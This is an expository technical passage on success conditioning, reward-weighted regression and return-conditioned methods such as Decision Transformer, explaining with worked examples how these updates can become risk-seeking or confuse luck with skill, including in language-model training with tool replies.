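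### What repeated conditioning optimizes

Conditioning on success is also a common way to improve a policy without planning. A designer collects runs, keeps the successful ones and trains the agent to imitate them. If an action leads to success with probability Q(s, a), and the policy succeeds from the state with probability V(s), Bayes' rule gives the new policy

π_new(a | s) = π(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s).

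*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that this update never lowers the probability of success, but the improvement can be very small. Suppose one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the agent initially picks each half the time. One update raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. It takes about 230 updates before the agent chooses the better action 99% of the time.

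In *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, Brun and Sun (2026) study the same update with Q and V as expected returns instead of probabilities. This version of the update is the same as reward-weighted regression, an older method that imitates past actions in proportion to the returns that followed them. They prove that repeating the update leads to the highest expected return achievable with the actions the initial policy sometimes takes, provided that no reward is negative and every state starts with a positive value. So weighting by return does not by itself make an agent risk-seeking.

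The attitude to risk comes from how the weight depends on the return. In a one-step task, repeated conditioning favours the action with the highest mean weight:

| Weight given to a run | Mean weight of sure 5 | Mean weight of 1% chance of 11 | Criterion optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 5 | 0.11 | mean return |
| exp(G) | 148 | 600 | entropic, β = −1 |
| 1 if G is at least 10, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.01 | probability of reaching 10 |

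From an even mix of the sure 5 and the gamble, one update with linear weights raises the share of the sure 5 to 98%. With exponential weights, one update instead raises the gamble's share to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. Programmers may choose exponential weights because they stay positive when returns are negative, and so change the objective unintentionally. Ito and Kashima note that an earlier control-as-inference algorithm by Chow and colleagues also produces risk-seeking policies.

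A threshold speeds up improvement by separating good runs from bad ones more sharply, but Russo shows that it also replaces the true objective with a proxy, which may favour different actions. With a threshold of 10, a single update makes the agent always take the 1% gamble.

### Asking for a high return

Return-conditioned methods, such as Decision Transformer, train a network on recorded runs to predict the next action from the current state and the return that the run went on to achieve. To use the network, a designer asks for a high return and carries out the action it predicts. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that with unlimited data the resulting policy is

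π(a | s, g) = π₀(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s),

where π₀ is the policy that produced the data and g is the requested return. If one action always returns 0.99 and another returns 1 with a 1% chance and otherwise 0, asking for 1 leads the agent to choose the gamble every time.

Asking for 0.99 would fix that example, but no requested return would fix another of theirs. A good action returns 1 with probability 99%, and a bad one with probability 1%; otherwise both return 0. The recorded agent took the good action only 1% of the time. Among runs that returned 1, half used the good action and half the bad one, so the new policy succeeds half the time instead of 99%. Asking for 0 is even worse. This failure is the timidity that Russo describes. The success rate has risen from about 2% to 50%, and further rounds of conditioning on fresh data would raise it towards 99%. Risk-seeking plays no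 part, since with returns of 0 and 1 the mean is just the probability of success. More rounds would not help in the example with the sure 0.99, because there the agent is pursuing the wrong objective.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also bound the shortfall between the requested and the average return. If each transition departs from its usual result with probability at most ε, the recorded runs reach the requested return with probability at least p, and the task has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most

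ε(1/p + 2)H².

This is 0 for a deterministic environment. With ε = 0.01, p = 0.1 and H = 10, it is already 12, which is more than the largest possible return.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) tested the problem in *You Can't Count on Luck* with a gambling task. A safe action always pays 1, and one of two gambles pays 1 half the time but has a mean of −2.5. A third of the recorded runs that earned exactly 1 took that gamble, so an agent that imitates these runs earns −0.17 on average, however much data it has.

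They compared Decision Transformer with CQL, a method that estimates expected values, and with their own method, ESPER. The scores are averages over three training runs, with each method's target tuned for the best result and a maximum possible score of 1:

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Simplified version of the puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

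Return conditioning did no better on the game 2048 when it was trained on all 5 million recorded steps instead of 5% of them. Paster and colleagues argue that researchers had overlooked the problem because the usual benchmarks (simulated robots and Atari games) are deterministic or nearly so.

"You Can't Count on Luck" proves that an agent trained by conditioning on a goal can reliably achieve it only if the conditioning leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. Conditioning on a high return usually changes them, for the same reason that conditioning on "success" does in control as inference. The paper's method, ESPER, groups runs so that knowing a run's group does not help predict the environment's next state. It then conditions on a group's average return, so that lucky and unlucky runs of the same behaviour get the same value. ESPER depends on learning a good model of the environment,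 and its results can vary with how the runs are grouped.

### Language models and their tools

Reinforcement learning for language models usually maximizes a score u minus a penalty, with weight τ, for drifting from a reference model. For a single answer y to a prompt x, the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(u(x, y)/τ).

This is also the exact-inference policy, with the reference model as the prior over actions. The two policies are the same because the environment is deterministic. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the environment only appends it. Conditioning on success therefore cannot change the dynamics. Russo notes that imitation cannot re-create lucky draws, but here the environment makes no random draws. If the grader gave random scores, the two policies would differ, since exact inference would favor answers with a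 small chance of a very high score.

Tools can break it too, because a model that searches the web, calls an unreliable service or talks to a person receives replies that it does not control. *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution* (2025) inserts such replies into the trajectory and maximizes expected return, which is risk-neutral. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) shows that the penalty for a whole conversation splits into penalties on the model's choices in individual states, so the environment's probabilities cancel.

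Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, derive the best policy for this setting. It averages over a tool's replies in the ordinary way and uses the exponential only for the model's own choices, as in the corrected method. But they found that a common shortcut fails when replies are random. Direct preference optimization treats

τ Σ ln(π/π_ref)

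as the score of a run, up to a constant for each prompt. The true score contains one more term, the sum over tool calls of

V(next state) − E[V(next state)].

This term measures luck. If a search has a 1% chance of finding something worth 11 and is otherwise worthless, its expected value is 0.11, so the term is 10.89 after a lucky search and −0.11 after an unlucky one. The shortcut omits this term, so luck is counted as an effect of the model's choices.

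The shortcut errs differently from exact inference and can overvalue one gamble while undervaluing another. Suppose τ = 1 and people compare runs that use this search with runs worth a sure 5, following the Bradley–Terry model. They prefer the search in about 1.7% of comparisons, so the shortcut values it at 0.92 instead of 0.11. It values an even chance of 11 or 0 at 5.01 instead of 5.5.

Xiong and colleagues avoid the problem by using a code interpreter, which always returns the same output for the same code. Their training raised one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 77.5% to 83.9%. For random replies, they suggest estimating the missing term with a separate value network, but leave this to future work.

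They also exclude the tool's replies from the training loss, whereas some earlier methods treated replies as text that the model had written. If a designer trains on successful runs without this exclusion, the model learns both to imitate the actions and to predict the lucky replies that followed. Its distribution over trajectories then includes altered dynamics, which the variational correction was meant to rule out.

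Pass-or-fail rewards reduce the danger of risk-seeking but do not remove it. If every outcome scores 1 or 0, exact inference ranks single actions by their probability of success, as expected return does. Partial credit can reverse this ranking. At τ = 0.1, exact inference assigns a value of 0.54 to a 1% chance of full marks, which ranks it above a guaranteed half mark.
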